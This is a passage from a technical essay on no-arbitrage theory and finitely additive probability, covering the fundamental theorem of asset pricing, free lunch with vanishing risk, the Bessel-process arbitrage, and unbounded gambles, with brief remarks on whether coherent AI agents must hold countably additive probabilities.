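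Before roll n, the price is 2/2^n. A 6 lowers it by 1/2^n, and any other number raises it by (n² + 2n)/2^n. The expected price change is zero if the probability of a number other than 6 is 1/(n + 1)², which is 1/4 on the first roll and 1/9 on the second. Under these probabilities, the chance that the first n rolls are all sixes is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which tends to 1/2 as n grows.

| First number other than 6 | Final price | Chance with a fair die | Pricing probability |
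|---|---|---|---|
| Roll 1 | 2.500 | 0.833 | 0.250 |
| Roll 2 | 2.500 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| Roll 3 | 2.125 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Roll 4 | 1.625 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Any later roll | 1.156 or less | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Never | – | 0 | 0.500 |

The pricing measure assigns probability one half to rolling sixes forever, which has probability zero with a fair die. So no equivalent pricing measure exists, even though every roll can bring either a gain or a loss and no strategy that ends by a fixed date is an arbitrage.

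Yet a risk-neutral trader, who cares only about his average wealth, has a best plan if his wealth net of loans may never fall below zero. With the fair die and a starting wealth of 1, he should borrow another 1, buy two units and sell them after the first roll. If the roll is a 6, he has just enough to repay the loan. Otherwise he has 4 left after repaying it, so his average is 3.33. He can't do better, because a claim that pays 1 only if the game ends on roll 1 costs 0.25 and pays with probability 0.833, and every other outcome has a lower ratio of probability to price.

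The risk-neutral trader passes up a trade that others would find hard to resist. Starting with about 0.45, a trader can buy and sell the asset so that he ends with exactly 1 unless the first ten rolls are all sixes, which has a chance of one in 60 million. But this trade returns only 2.2 on average for each unit spent, so the risk-neutral trader prefers his riskier plan, and the debt limit stops him from pursuing both on any scale he likes. His satisfaction with his plan is therefore weak evidence that nothing resembling an arbitrage remains.

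Back and Pliska trace the failure to a pricing rule with a purely finitely additive part, like that of the agent with half its probability missing. Berti and colleagues confirm that a finitely additive pricing probability exists here and gives zero to exactly the events that have zero probability under the reference measure. It assigns 1/(2n(n + 1)) to each roll n, and the other half of the probability stays on the rolls above N, however large N is.

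Balbás and colleagues prefer to add the state "six for ever" and assign the missing half to it. Their general result covers markets with infinitely many dates and finitely many assets, where traders can distinguish at most countably many cases at each date. Such a market has no arbitrage exactly when, after adding any missing states, some countably additive probability makes all prices fair and agrees with the reference measure about which events are impossible *by each date*. The two may still disagree about which events are impossible over the whole future. In the coin examples no states are missing, and Q already has this property.

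Berti and colleagues also prove that the biased coin of Dalang and colleagues has no equivalent pricing measure, even a finitely additive one. Suppose that the price rises or falls by 1 at each date and that the true chance of a rise is 0.4. Fair pricing gives every finite pattern of rises and falls the probability it would have with a fair coin. A finitely additive pricing measure that gave zero probability to the same events as the true measure would need a countably additive part that did so too. But that part could not exceed the fair coin's probability for any event, so it would give zero to a long-run proportion of 0.4 rises, which has true probability one.

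A finitely additive pricing probability does exist if we require only that it assign zero to every event with reference probability zero, and let it assign zero to other events too. An agent that held this probability would be certain that 40% of all moves are rises in the long run, but would price every finite pattern of moves as if each move had a 50% chance of being a rise.

### Why finitely many dates are enough

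Dalang and colleagues proved that none of this can happen with finitely many dates and finitely many assets, however many states there are. The absence of arbitrage is then equivalent to the existence of an equivalent pricing measure, and the measure is countably additive. Their proof has three stages:

1. If a strategy over the whole period is an arbitrage, then so is some trade that lasts a single step and begins after some particular history. It is therefore enough to study one step at a time.
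2. For one asset, the absence of arbitrage over one step means that the price can both rise and fall, or else cannot change. One can then give the possible changes new positive weights that make the average change zero. With several assets, the same must hold for every portfolio.
3. Starting from the last date and working backwards, one chooses such weights for each step and multiplies them together. After rescaling, the product turns the reference measure into the pricing measure.

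The second stage works even if the average change is infinite. Suppose the price falls by 1 with probability 1/2 and rises by 2^n with probability 1/2^(n+1), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each rise adds 1/2 to the average change, so the average change is infinite. If we lower the probability of a rise of 2^n to (3/4)/4^n, the rises have a total probability of 1/4 and contribute 0.75 to the average. The fall then has probability 3/4 and contributes -0.75, so the average change is zero.

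With infinitely many dates, the third stage can fail. In the coin example, the weight at each step is 1 − a(n) after a rise and 1 + a(n) after a fall. If a(n) is always 0.5, one rise and one fall together multiply the product of the weights by 0.75. The product therefore shrinks to zero on almost every sequence of tosses, so it cannot define an equivalent pricing measure. The exploiter who invested a fixed fraction of his wealth grew rich because his wealth was one divided by this product.

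The theorem also requires finitely many assets. Balbás and Downarowicz (2004), in *Infinitely many securities and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing*, discuss an example of Schachermayer's with a single payoff date. The states are 1, 2, 3, …, all with positive reference probability, and asset n costs nothing, pays 1 in state n and loses 1 in state n + 1. An equivalent pricing measure would have to make every state equally likely, as in de Finetti's lottery, so none exists. An exploiter who takes the first hundred assets gains 1 in state 1, loses 1 in state 101 and breaks even otherwise. By taking more assets, he can move the loss to as late a state as he likes. They add that the same asset at two dates can count as two assets, so a market with infinitely many dates also has infinitely many assets.

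Fixing the number of trading dates is sufficient, but not necessary, for the plain absence of arbitrage to guarantee an equivalent pricing measure. Fukasawa (2026), in *Fundamental Theorem of Discrete Asset Pricing*, lets traders act at any instant during a fixed period but assumes that prices move in discrete amounts, as they do when exchanges quote them in whole cents. Specifically, after adjusting for interest, any bounded range contains only finitely many possible prices. Each price path therefore changes finitely many times, but the number of changes has no upper limit across paths. If traders also have a fixed credit limit, the plain absence of arbitrage is again enough to guarantee such a measure.

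This theorem would not apply to the earlier examples even if all their trading took place in one afternoon. The coin's price would have to change infinitely often before the close. The die's price changes only finitely often with probability one, but it can halve any number of times. It therefore has infinitely many possible values between 0 and 1, and an exchange that quoted only whole cents could not list it.

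Fukasawa's pricing measure makes prices fair in a slightly weaker sense than before. For example, a price might start at 1 and then, at each of infinitely many moments before the close, either double or drop to zero for good, with equal chances. Each move is fair, and so is any plan to stop trading once the price reaches a chosen level. But by the close the price is zero with probability one, so its expected closing value is 0 rather than 1. An exploiter who sold the asset at 1 and bought it back at the close would be sure to gain 1, if he had a lender willing to wait however many times the price doubled first.

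## Conditions that restore a pricing measure: no free lunch and vanishing risk

The coin, the die and the endless list of assets have no equivalent pricing measure, even though none of them allows an arbitrage. In each, the exploiter has a sequence of trades that comes as close to an arbitrage as he likes. Finance theorists recovered the theorem by ruling out these sequences as well as arbitrages. They had to decide what counts as close and how much the exploiter may lose along the way, and their answers changed between 1981 and 1994.

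### Kreps's condition

With infinitely many dimensions, the separation argument can fail because achievable gains may approach a limit that is not itself achievable. In 1981 David Kreps proposed adding such limits to the achievable gains and checking the enlarged set for an arbitrage. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* describes his construction, which has four steps:

1. Collect the gains from all trades that cost nothing.
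2. Add every result the exploiter could reach from these by throwing money away. For example, if he can win 3 or lose 1, he can also win 2 or lose 1.
3. Add every payoff that these results approach.
4. Check whether the enlarged set contains a payoff that is never negative and has a positive chance, under the reference measure, of being above zero. If it contains none, the prices allow no free lunch.

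We can picture what "approach" means here with a finite panel of forecasters, each with a countably additive probability that gives zero to every event the reference measure rules out. A payoff belongs to the enlarged set if, for every such panel and every tolerance, however small, the exploiter has a result whose expected value for each member is within that tolerance of the payoff's. Mathematicians call this enlarged set the weak-star closure. The exploiter who buys the coin's asset at 1 and sells at 2 has a free lunch in this sense, because if he sets his deadline late enough, every member of the panel is nearly certain that he will gain at least 1.

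Kreps proved that, for prices that are bounded at each date, there is no free lunch if and only if an equivalent pricing measure exists. Schachermayer calls this the Kreps–Yan theorem because J. A. Yan independently proved a similar result in another context.

The proof treats one event at a time. If an event A has positive reference probability, a free ticket on A would be an arbitrage, so the ticket is not in the enlarged set. That set is closed and convex, so there is a gap between it and the ticket, and the separation argument works again. It gives a countably additive measure under which the ticket has a positive value and no achievable gain does. Each event may need its own measure, but a weighted average of countably many of them gives positive weight to every event with positive reference probability. After rescaling, this average is the pricing measure.

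*The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* calls the assumption about throwing money away "seemingly ridiculous", but the theorem fails without it. Suppose that trade n gains 1 with probability 1 − 2/n, gains n² with probability 1/n, and loses 1 with probability 1/n. The average gain is close to n, so it grows without bound and the results have no limit. If the exploiter discards whatever he wins above 1, his average gain is 1 − 2/n, and the results approach a certain gain of 1. If he discards nothing, only the n² gains keep the results from approaching this limit.

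The theorem also depends on how closeness is defined. Schachermayer's *No Arbitrage* answers a conjecture of Kreps's with a counterexample that uses a peculiar definition. The prices in the counterexample allow no free lunch, but no positive pricing rule that is continuous under that definition fits them.

### Limiting the exploiter's loss

The usual reason for excluding arbitrage from a market model is that somebody would take the free profit until it disappeared. Schachermayer doubts that this reasoning applies to a free lunch, because taking one may require "rather imprudent arbitrageurs". Each larger panel of forecasters may require a different trade, and the worst possible losses on these trades may grow without limit.

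His alternative condition, *no free lunch with bounded risk*, considers only trades that never lose more than 1. It forbids any sequence of these trades whose payoffs converge, in almost every state, to a limit that is never negative and has a positive chance of being above zero. The limit may be infinite in some states, and allowing this has the same effect as letting traders throw money away.

Schachermayer proves that, when there are finitely many assets and trading takes place at discrete dates, this condition holds exactly when an equivalent pricing measure exists. The result allows infinitely many dates and unbounded prices.

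Freddy Delbaen proved the same equivalence for bounded prices that move continuously. Schachermayer extended it to bounded prices that also jump at moments known in advance, such as elections or earnings announcements. The equivalence can fail when prices jump without warning. Delbaen and Schachermayer found a market that has no equivalent pricing measure, even though it satisfies the condition when each strategy consists of finitely many purchases and sales.

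### Letting the loss shrink to zero

Delbaen and Schachermayer (1997) summarize their 1994 solution in *Non-Arbitrage and the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*. It allows the exploiter more trades and limits his losses more tightly.

The exploiter may now adjust his holdings at every instant. His strategy must be *admissible*, meaning that his running loss never exceeds some fixed amount M. M can differ between strategies but must be finite for each, which rules out doubling the stake after every loss.

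A *free lunch with vanishing risk* consists of a payoff g and a sequence of admissible strategies. The payoff is never negative and has a positive chance of being above zero, and the nth strategy yields at least g − 1/n in almost every state. If payoffs are in dollars, the hundredth strategy falls short of g by at most one cent in those states. Prices satisfy no free lunch with vanishing risk (NFLVR) if no such payoff and sequence exist.

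The limit on losses alone would make this condition weaker than Schachermayer's. The exploiter who buys the coin's asset at 1 and sets a deadline can lose almost his whole stake, however late the deadline, so his plans do not have vanishing risk. But the condition also allows a larger set of trades, which makes up for this. An exploiter may now plan to hold the asset until its price reaches 2, with no deadline, and this counts as one admissible strategy. With a drift of 0.5, this strategy wins almost surely, so it is an ordinary arbitrage.

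Delbaen and Schachermayer's theorem states that if the price is a locally bounded semimartingale, it satisfies NFLVR exactly when some probability equivalent to the reference measure makes the price a local martingale. The technical terms mean the following:

- *Semimartingales* are the price processes for which mathematicians can define the gains from continuous trading. Delbaen and Schachermayer also prove that a locally bounded price has to be one if it satisfies even a weak form of NFLVR in which strategies have only finitely many purchases and sales.
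- A price is *locally bounded* if there is a series of stopping rules, each of which keeps it within fixed bounds, and which almost surely stop interfering before the end as one goes along the series. Every price that moves continuously qualifies, since one can stop it when it first reaches 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.
- A price is a *local martingale* if it is a fair game up to each rule in such a series. It need not be fair over the whole period.

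One example is an asset whose price keeps doubling until it drops to zero, which almost surely happens before the close. NFLVR does not protect a buyer who pays 1 for this asset, because an exploiter would have to sell it short with no upper limit on the running loss, and such a strategy is not admissible.

Yan later allowed credit to grow with the price. The exploiter can sell this asset short if he may owe up to M(1 + price), as though he had M shares and M in cash as security. For positive prices, there is no free lunch with vanishing risk under this rule if and only if some equivalent pricing measure makes prices fair over the whole period.

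### Why the measure is countably additive

NFLVR guarantees a countably additive pricing measure. It measures closeness by the worst case, as de Finetti's condition does, so the separation argument would be expected to give only a finitely additive probability. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* describes the reason it gives more as "a little miracle". If prices satisfy NFLVR, the set of bounded results that the exploiter can reach, after throwing money away, already contains every payoff that Kreps's third step would add, so Kreps's argument applies and supplies the countably additive measure.

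To prove this, Delbaen and Schachermayer take any sequence of strategies that each risk at most 1. They average later and later members of the sequence to obtain results that converge to some payoff. There may be no single strategy that produces exactly that payoff, so they show that some admissible strategy does at least as well, and the exploiter can throw away the difference.

The proof involves finding a strategy that no other improves on, because a limit can be wasteful. For example, a roulette player who leaves his stake and all his winnings on the table until he loses is following an admissible strategy, but he is sure to lose his stake and would do better not to play. The central lemma shows that for every such limit, there is a result that is at least as good and cannot be improved.

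The same lemma implies that, under NFLVR with bounded prices, the lowest cost of covering a new payoff equals its highest expected value under the equivalent measures that make prices local martingales. If this cost is finite, some admissible strategy achieves it, whereas with coherent prices in general it may be only a limit.

The full proof is long, and Kardaras considers it almost impossible to present in graduate courses. Computer verification has so far focused on simpler versions of the theorem. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (2026) covers the case of finitely many states with several assets and the case of a single trading period. For finitely many dates and infinitely many states, it reduces the theorem of Dalang and colleagues to a one-period step, which it assumes without proof.

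### Limited profit as a separate condition

Delbaen and Schachermayer show that NFLVR combines two requirements, the absence of arbitrage and *no unbounded profit with bounded risk*. The second means that for any small probability p, there is an amount that no exploiter with a credit limit of 1 can win with probability greater than p. Logical induction restricts its traders in a similar way.

If an agent allows no arbitrage but fails NFLVR, and will trade in any quantity, an exploiter can impose unlimited losses on it at negligible risk to himself. Suppose his strategy number 10,000 yields at least g − 0.0001, and strategy number one million yields at least g − 0.000001. Multiplying the first by 100 yields at least 100g − 0.01, and multiplying the second by 10,000 yields at least 10,000g − 0.01. He risks at most one cent in either case.

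Fukasawa proves that if any bounded range contains only finitely many possible prices, as when prices are quoted in whole cents, then the absence of arbitrage makes large profits unlikely for all strategies at once. Suppose the price changes by one cent at a time and could always move either way. An exploiter with $1 to lose can hold at most 100 units, since a fall would otherwise leave him in debt. Each change therefore at most doubles his wealth, and after N changes he has at most $2^N, whatever his strategy. Since N is finite on every price path, this common bound makes large profits unlikely for every strategy.

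Unlimited profit is equivalent to *arbitrage of the first kind*. This is a prize that is never negative, has a positive chance of being above zero, and can be secured by an exploiter from any positive starting capital, however small, without going into debt. Kardaras proves the equivalence by rescaling. If someone who starts with 1 has a fixed positive chance of reaching any amount, however large, then someone who starts with a thousandth has the same chance of reaching a thousandth of that amount, which can still be large.

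If there is no arbitrage of the first kind, a pricing rule still exists, but it may not be a probability measure. Kardaras (2009), in *Market Viability via Absence of Arbitrage of the First Kind*, proves that this condition holds exactly when there is a *deflator*, a random discount factor that starts at 1 and stays positive. Multiplying the wealth of any trader who stays out of debt by the deflator gives a local martingale. If the deflator's final value averages 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by it gives an equivalent probability measure. If the average is lower, the resulting probabilities total less than 1.

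### A share that never reaches zero

The standard example with a missing part is the three-dimensional Bessel process. The share price S is the distance from the origin of a particle that starts at distance 1 and moves at random in three-dimensional space. The price moves continuously and almost surely never reaches zero, because its upward drift, 1/S, grows as S falls.

Suppose an agent buys and sells the share at its current price and believes that the price has no drift and could fall to zero and stay there. The agent calculates that this will happen within a year with probability 0.317. A ticket that pays 1 at the end of the year unless the share has reached zero is therefore worth 0.683 to the agent. An exploiter who knows that the price follows the Bessel process is certain that the ticket will pay.

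He can reproduce the ticket by trading only the share. *Hedging under arbitrage* (2010) derives the cheapest strategy, which costs 2Φ(1) − 1, or 0.683, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An earlier strategy had cost Φ(1), or 0.841. The exploiter borrows 0.683, buys 0.484 of a share and keeps the rest in cash. From then on, he adjusts his holding so that his portfolio has the following values:

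| Share price | Half a year left | A tenth of a year left | A hundredth of a year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.683 |
| 0.50 | 0.520 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| 1.00 | 0.843 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 2.00 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the end of the year he has 1, repays the loan and keeps 0.317. This is an admissible arbitrage, so NFLVR fails. But he needs a lender who won't demand repayment early. If the share is at 0.10 after six months, his holdings are worth 0.112, which is 0.571 less than he owes. *Exploiting arbitrage requires short selling* (2020) states that no arbitrage exists here for a trader whose portfolio may never be worth less than zero.

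The deflator is 1/S, so if a trader starts with 1 and stays out of debt, his final wealth divided by the share price averages at most 1. The share is nearly certain to stay below 10 over a year, so his chance of reaching 1,000 in that time is at most about 1%.

It also gives a best plan to some traders, such as one who wants the highest average logarithm of final wealth. *Market viability and martingale measures under partial information* (2013) shows that he should put all his wealth into the share and hold it. The average logarithm of a ratio is never above the logarithm of its average, so for any other plan the average logarithm of wealth divided by S is at most zero. If he put everything into the arbitrage instead, each 1 he owns would become a certain 1.46 after a year. Holding the share is better by his standard, because it gives the same average logarithm as a certain 1.68.

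Karatzas and Kardaras (2008), in *The numeraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models*, show that the limit on profit is the minimal assumption for problems of this kind. Without it, a trader who always wants more can keep improving his plan. In the journal version, they argue that optimization should find and use arbitrage opportunities, and that models containing them need not be banned.

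Kardaras connects the deflator to finitely additive probability by proving that a market has no arbitrage of the first kind exactly when some finitely additive probability makes prices local martingales and is countably additive up to each of a sequence of stopping rules. For the Bessel share, this probability has a countably additive part of 0.683 and a purely finitely additive part of 0.317. It values a guaranteed payment of 1 at 1, although the exploiter can produce that payment for 0.683. Kardaras also proves that if such a probability values every debt-free strategy at no more than its cost, the market satisfies NFLVR.

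### How much credit, and in what units

Several of these conditions differ mainly in how much debt they allow the exploiter. *On weak notions of no-arbitrage in a 1D general diffusion market* (2025) and *Contingent Claim Valuation under Increasing Profit, Strong Arbitrage* (2026) study the weakest of them. They use "strong arbitrage" to mean a gain made without ever having a net loss, which differs from Maggis's definition.

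| What the exploiter obtains | Debt he may run up | Possible with the Bessel share? |
|---|---|---|
| A gain that never falls ("increasing profit") | None | No |
| A gain without ever being behind | None | No |
| A fixed prize from any starting capital (arbitrage of the first kind) | As little as he likes | No |
| An arbitrage | Any fixed amount | Yes |

Whether an arbitrage is possible also depends on the unit in which the lender measures the debt. Delbaen and Schachermayer describe two countries whose exchange rate follows the Bessel process. Residents of one can make an arbitrage by trading the other's currency, but residents of the other cannot. The exploiter above never owes more than 0.683 in money, but his debt in shares grows without limit if the price approaches zero, so a lender who set the limit in shares would stop him. *On optimal arbitrage* (2010) likewise finds an arbitrage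 relative to money here but none relative to the share.

Platen and Fergusson (2025), in *Free Lunches with Vanishing Risks Most Likely Exist*, argue that real stock markets permit a similar trade. Using data on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, they simulate a portfolio that starts at the end of 1997 with about 40% in the index and the rest in a savings account. It was designed to be worth 1 unit of the savings account by March 2025. It cost less than 0.82, so it gained more than 0.18 after repayment of the initial loan. Its value stayed within 0.0006 of what their formula predicted. They repeated the test on 8,475 such contracts with terms of 15 to 17 years and rejected the hypothesis that no free lunch with vanishing risk exists.

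Their data show that the strategy would have made money, but not that it couldn't have lost. The contracts overlap heavily, and 54 years of prices contain only three separate periods of 15 years. A portfolio with 40% in shares would also have earned an ordinary risk premium. They describe the vanishing risk as a small *probability* of ending with a loss, whereas Delbaen and Schachermayer require the *size* of the worst loss to shrink.

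### Infinitely many assets

Delbaen and Schachermayer's theorem covers finitely many assets, and it fails for the infinite sequence of assets that each gain or lose 1. If an exploiter can hold only finitely many of them at once, there is no free lunch with vanishing risk, but no equivalent pricing measure exists.

*A New Perspective on the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* (Cuchiero, Klein and Teichmann, 2014) solves this by also letting the exploiter hold limits of finite portfolios that all have the same credit limit. Roughly, a sequence of portfolios has a limit if their gains over every period become almost the same. On the endless list, the portfolios that hold only asset 1, only asset 2, and so on have a limit that gains 1 almost surely. This limit is an arbitrage, so allowing limits exposes the problem.

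With limits included, the market has no free lunch with vanishing risk exactly when a *separating measure* exists. This is a countably additive probability, equivalent to the reference measure, under which no admissible portfolio has a positive expected gain. The result holds even for uncountably many assets, such as a bond for every possible maturity date. If an asset's gains are bounded, the exploiter can take either side, so its price is fair under this measure. If they are unbounded, the measure may rule out only favourable trades, so its price need not be fair.

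Without a common credit limit, even an agent with perfectly accurate countably additive probabilities would count as exploitable. Cuchiero and her co-authors describe a sequence of assets that are all fair under the reference measure. If strategy n may lose up to n, the gains approach a profit that rises steadily from 0 to 1 without risk.

These theorems still need one reference measure. In *Quantitative Halmos-Savage theorems and robust large financial markets*, Cuchiero, Klein and colleagues (2025) replace it with a set of probabilities for each market in a growing sequence, when trading lasts one period. They distinguish two kinds of exploitation. In the first, the exploiter's worst loss shrinks to zero while he keeps some fixed chance of a gain. In the second, his worst loss stays bounded while his chance of a gain approaches 1. The endless list of assets permits only the second kind.

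Under a technical condition, they prove that the first kind is impossible exactly when every sequence of reference probabilities has a matching sequence of pricing measures. The sequences match if any events whose pricing probabilities shrink to zero also have reference probabilities that shrink to zero. They also find that the limiting market can be free of arbitrage while the sequence of markets permits one of these profits, and that the reverse can happen, so checking the limit does not replace checking the sequence.

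### What the argument about agents must now assume

To conclude that an unexploitable agent's prices come from a countably additive probability, a proponent must also assume that the agent resists approximate exploitation. The added assumption is small if approximate exploitation requires the exploiter's possible loss to shrink to zero. An agent that fails only this part of NFLVR can lose unlimited amounts to someone who risks a cent, and a capable agent has at least as much reason to avoid that as to avoid a small certain loss.

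Delbaen and Schachermayer acknowledge a drawback of their condition, which is that it has to cover strategies more general than finitely many purchases and sales. The exploiter's larger set of trades is therefore harder to justify, because no exploiter can carry out infinitely many trades.

On the infinite list of assets, the finite trade that a proponent might call close enough to exploitation is a single bet with a 0.9999 chance of winning 1 and a 0.0001 chance of losing 1. Counting this as exploitation would mean also counting any sufficiently favourable bet against a poor forecaster. If it doesn't count, an agent facing only finite trades can be unexploitable with a pricing probability that is only finitely additive.

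The proponent also has to limit the exploiter's credit, because otherwise the exploiter could exploit every agent that accepts fair bets by doubling the stake. The argument about AI does not specify the size or unit of this limit. A competitor with access to 0.70 in cash can exploit the agent that trades the Bessel share, but one who may never go into debt cannot.

Finally, NFLVR can fail for an agent that already has the properties the argument is meant to establish. The agent that trades the Bessel share has a countably additive probability under which all its trades are fair. It fails the condition because it assigns probability 0.317 to an event that has probability zero under the reference measure. To pass, it would have to assign probability zero to exactly the same events as the reference measure, and the argument about agents gives no reason to expect this from consistency alone.

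## Unbounded payoffs: when a coherent price differs from the expected value

De Finetti's theorem covers bounded gambles, for which an agent's probabilities determine its prices. When a gamble can pay without limit, the probabilities no longer determine its price, even if they are countably additive and correct.

### A gamble worth 2 at a price of 4

A gamble pays n if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. This happens with probability 2^(−n), so the gamble's expected value is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. Suppose an agent prices every bounded gamble at its expected value. Schervish and colleagues show that the agent can then choose any price from 2 upward for this gamble, including 4, without allowing a Dutch book or an arbitrage.

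An agent who prices the gamble below 2 can be exploited with a capped version of it. If the payoff is capped at 10, the capped gamble is worth 1.998, and the agent will pay that much for it. An exploiter who buys the full gamble from the agent at 1.9 and sells the agent the capped one gains at least 0.098 in every state. Raising the cap brings the capped gamble's value as close to 2 as the exploiter likes, so the same trade works against any price below 2.

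At a price of 4, he would do the reverse, selling the agent the full gamble and buying the capped one. This puts him 2.002 ahead, but he owes n − 10 whenever n is above 10, so he loses money from state 13 onward. The chance of that is only 1 in 4,096, but his debt has no limit, and no finite set of bounded gambles can cover it. He still has a free lunch, because in any given state he ends up about 2 ahead if he sets the cap high enough.

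Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane call the excess of a price over the expected value a "boost" in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. The boost of a sum of gambles is the sum of their boosts, and here every bounded gamble has a boost of zero. Changing the payoffs in the first million states adds a bounded gamble, so the boost stays at 2. Like a purely finitely additive probability, the boost cannot be attributed to any particular state.

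The boost also restricts the agent's other prices. A gamble that pays n² has an expected value of 6. But n² is never less than 1,000n − 250,000, so its boost is at least 1,000 times the boost of 2 on the gamble that pays n. Larger multiples of n give larger lower bounds, so no finite price is coherent. A gamble that pays √n grows too slowly to have any boost, so its price must equal its expected value.

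### Equal chances, unequal prices

If a second fair coin has its own gamble of the same kind, coherence allows the agent to price the two differently. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that it sometimes has to. Let X be the original gamble, and let one toss of another fair coin decide how W₁ and W₂ pay:

| Other coin | X pays | W₁ pays | W₂ pays | W₁ + W₂ − X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | n | n + 1 | 1 | 2 |
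| Tails | n | 1 | n + 1 | 2 |

All three gambles pay 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If the agent prices each of them at 4, the exploiter sells it W₁ and W₂ for 8 and buys X for 4, collecting a net 4. Because W₁ + W₂ − X = 2 in every state, he owes 2 and keeps the other 2 as a sure profit, which is a Dutch book. A common price *p* is coherent only if 2p − p = 2, so p must be 2, the expected value.

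The agent can keep its price of 4 for X if it prices W₁ and W₂ at 3 each. But all three offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so the agent's preferences then depend on something other than probability and utility.

A continuity rule would exclude such prices. Under this rule, if a sequence of nonnegative gambles rises towards another gamble in every state, their prices must approach its price. The prices of the capped gambles approach 2, so X would have to cost 2. De Finetti didn't make the rule a requirement of coherence, because it would also exclude probabilities that are only finitely additive.

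### Infinite prices

Now let the gamble pay 2^n in state n, as in the St. Petersburg paradox. A version that pays nothing after state k has an expected value of k, since each of the first k states contributes 1. Every finite price for the full gamble is therefore too low. If the agent quotes 10, the exploiter buys the gamble for 10, sells the agent for 11 the version that pays nothing after state 11, and keeps at least 1.

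Nobody can pay an infinite amount, so *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2013) takes an infinite price to mean that the agent will buy the gamble at any finite price but will not sell it at any finite price. The agent's prices are coherent if the bets it accepts allow no Dutch book. An agent that pays a billion for this gamble is coherent by that standard, although it recovers its money only if the first 29 tosses all land tails, a chance of one in 537 million.

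Seidenfeld and colleagues find a worse problem for an agent that is indifferent between gambles with the same distribution. Let Z pay 2^n if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Toss another fair coin, and let one new gamble pay 2^(n+1) after heads and 2 after tails, while a second does the reverse. Each has the same distribution as Z, but together they always pay 2 more than two units of Z. An agent that holds both will swap each for a unit of Z, and end up 2 worse off in every state.

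This sure loss takes two swaps, whereas McGee's takes infinitely many bets. It depends on payoffs that add up across trades, on gambles with infinite prices, and on indifference between gambles with the same distribution. Theories of expected utility usually assume this indifference. The coins' probabilities are countably additive, so the loss doesn't depend on merely finitely additive probability.

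### Why the currency matters

Schervish and colleagues also show that an agent's apparent probabilities can depend on the currency it bets in. Suppose there are three possible states, and for each one the agent pays a third of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 only in that state. A euro will be worth $1.10 in the first state, $1.20 in the second and $1.30 in the third, so the agent prices a euro now at $1.20. A ticket that pays €1 in the third state costs a third of $1.30, which is about €0.361 at that price. A €1 ticket on the first state costs about €0.306. If we read ticket prices as probabilities, the agent considers the states equally likely in dollars but not in euros.

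With bounded exchange rates, the ticket prices still add up to 1. But suppose a euro will be worth n dollars in state n, so that buying a euro amounts to buying the gamble that pays n. The agent's ticket prices then depend on what it pays for a euro:

| State | $1 ticket, in dollars | €1 ticket, in euros, if a euro costs $2 | €1 ticket, in euros, if a euro costs $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
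| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| All states | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At a price of $4, the agent's probability is countably additive in dollars but only finitely additive in euros. Its prices are coherent in both currencies or in neither, as long as a euro has a positive, finite price.

Whether the exploiter's debt has a limit also depends on the currency. If he sells a euro for $4 and buys the capped gamble, he could owe any number of dollars, but never more than one euro. So when one currency can become worth any amount of the other, the claim that "the agent has countably additive probabilities" is incomplete unless it specifies the currency the agent is betting in.

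### Prices that can jump without limit

The 1994 theorem on no free lunch with vanishing risk (NFLVR) applies only to locally bounded prices, which excludes some prices with unlimited jumps. Delbaen and Schachermayer (1998) removed this restriction by proving that NFLVR holds exactly when some probability equivalent to the reference measure makes the price a *sigma-martingale*, a weaker property than being a local martingale.

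Schachermayer, in *Equivalent martingale measures and ramifications*, explains the term with an example by M. Émery. A price stays at 0 until a random time t, when a fair coin decides whether it jumps up or down by 1/t. A jump at time 0.01 has size 100. Very early jumps are so large that the average jump size is infinite, so the average change is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Stopping early doesn't help, because the largest jumps come first.

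A trader can still turn this price into an ordinary fair game by holding t units at each time t, so that he wins or loses exactly 1. A price is a sigma-martingale if a trader can always hold some positive amount of it, set before each jump, so that his gains form a martingale. The definition permits jumps with no finite average size, provided that rescaling the position makes the bet fair.

Rescaling doesn't help the exploiter, because any admissible strategy in the original price is also an admissible strategy in the fair game, with different holdings, so its expected gain is at most zero. *On the Second Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* (2015) proves that every bounded sigma-martingale is a martingale, so the two terms are equivalent for bounded prices.

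When payoffs are unbounded, the credit limit can prevent traders from exploiting even very poor prices. Schachermayer considers an asset whose price changes once, by a normally distributed amount. Any holding, positive or negative, could lose more than any fixed limit, so the only admissible strategy is to hold nothing. NFLVR then holds even if the asset gains 100 on average and the agent sells it at a price of zero. The theorem guarantees that some equivalent probability makes the price fair, but that probability need not match anyone's beliefs.

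The agent that prices the first gamble at 4 benefits in the same way. An exploiter with a credit limit can buy the gamble, losing 2 on average, but cannot sell it. Carr and colleagues (2007) object that the limit rules out selling an asset short and buying it back later in almost any model, including the standard one for pricing options.

### Can an agent with unbounded utilities avoid sure losses?

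If the payoffs are in utility rather than money, these gambles become a problem for expected utility maximizers. McGee concluded from his infinite series of bets that a rational agent's utilities must have an upper bound. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Paul Christiano (2022) reaches a similar difficulty without using a series of bets or assuming that the agent has a utility function.

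He assumes an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. The agent would trade any prize for an even chance of the next prize or nothing, and would trade getting nothing for an even chance of the first prize. Now take a lottery that gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. Making the trade after every outcome gives the agent something it prefers in each case. But the trades turn the 1/2 chance of nothing into a 1/4 chance of the first prize, the 1/4 chance of the first prize into a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on, leaving a 1/2 chance of nothing. The result is the original lottery, so the agent must prefer that lottery to itself.

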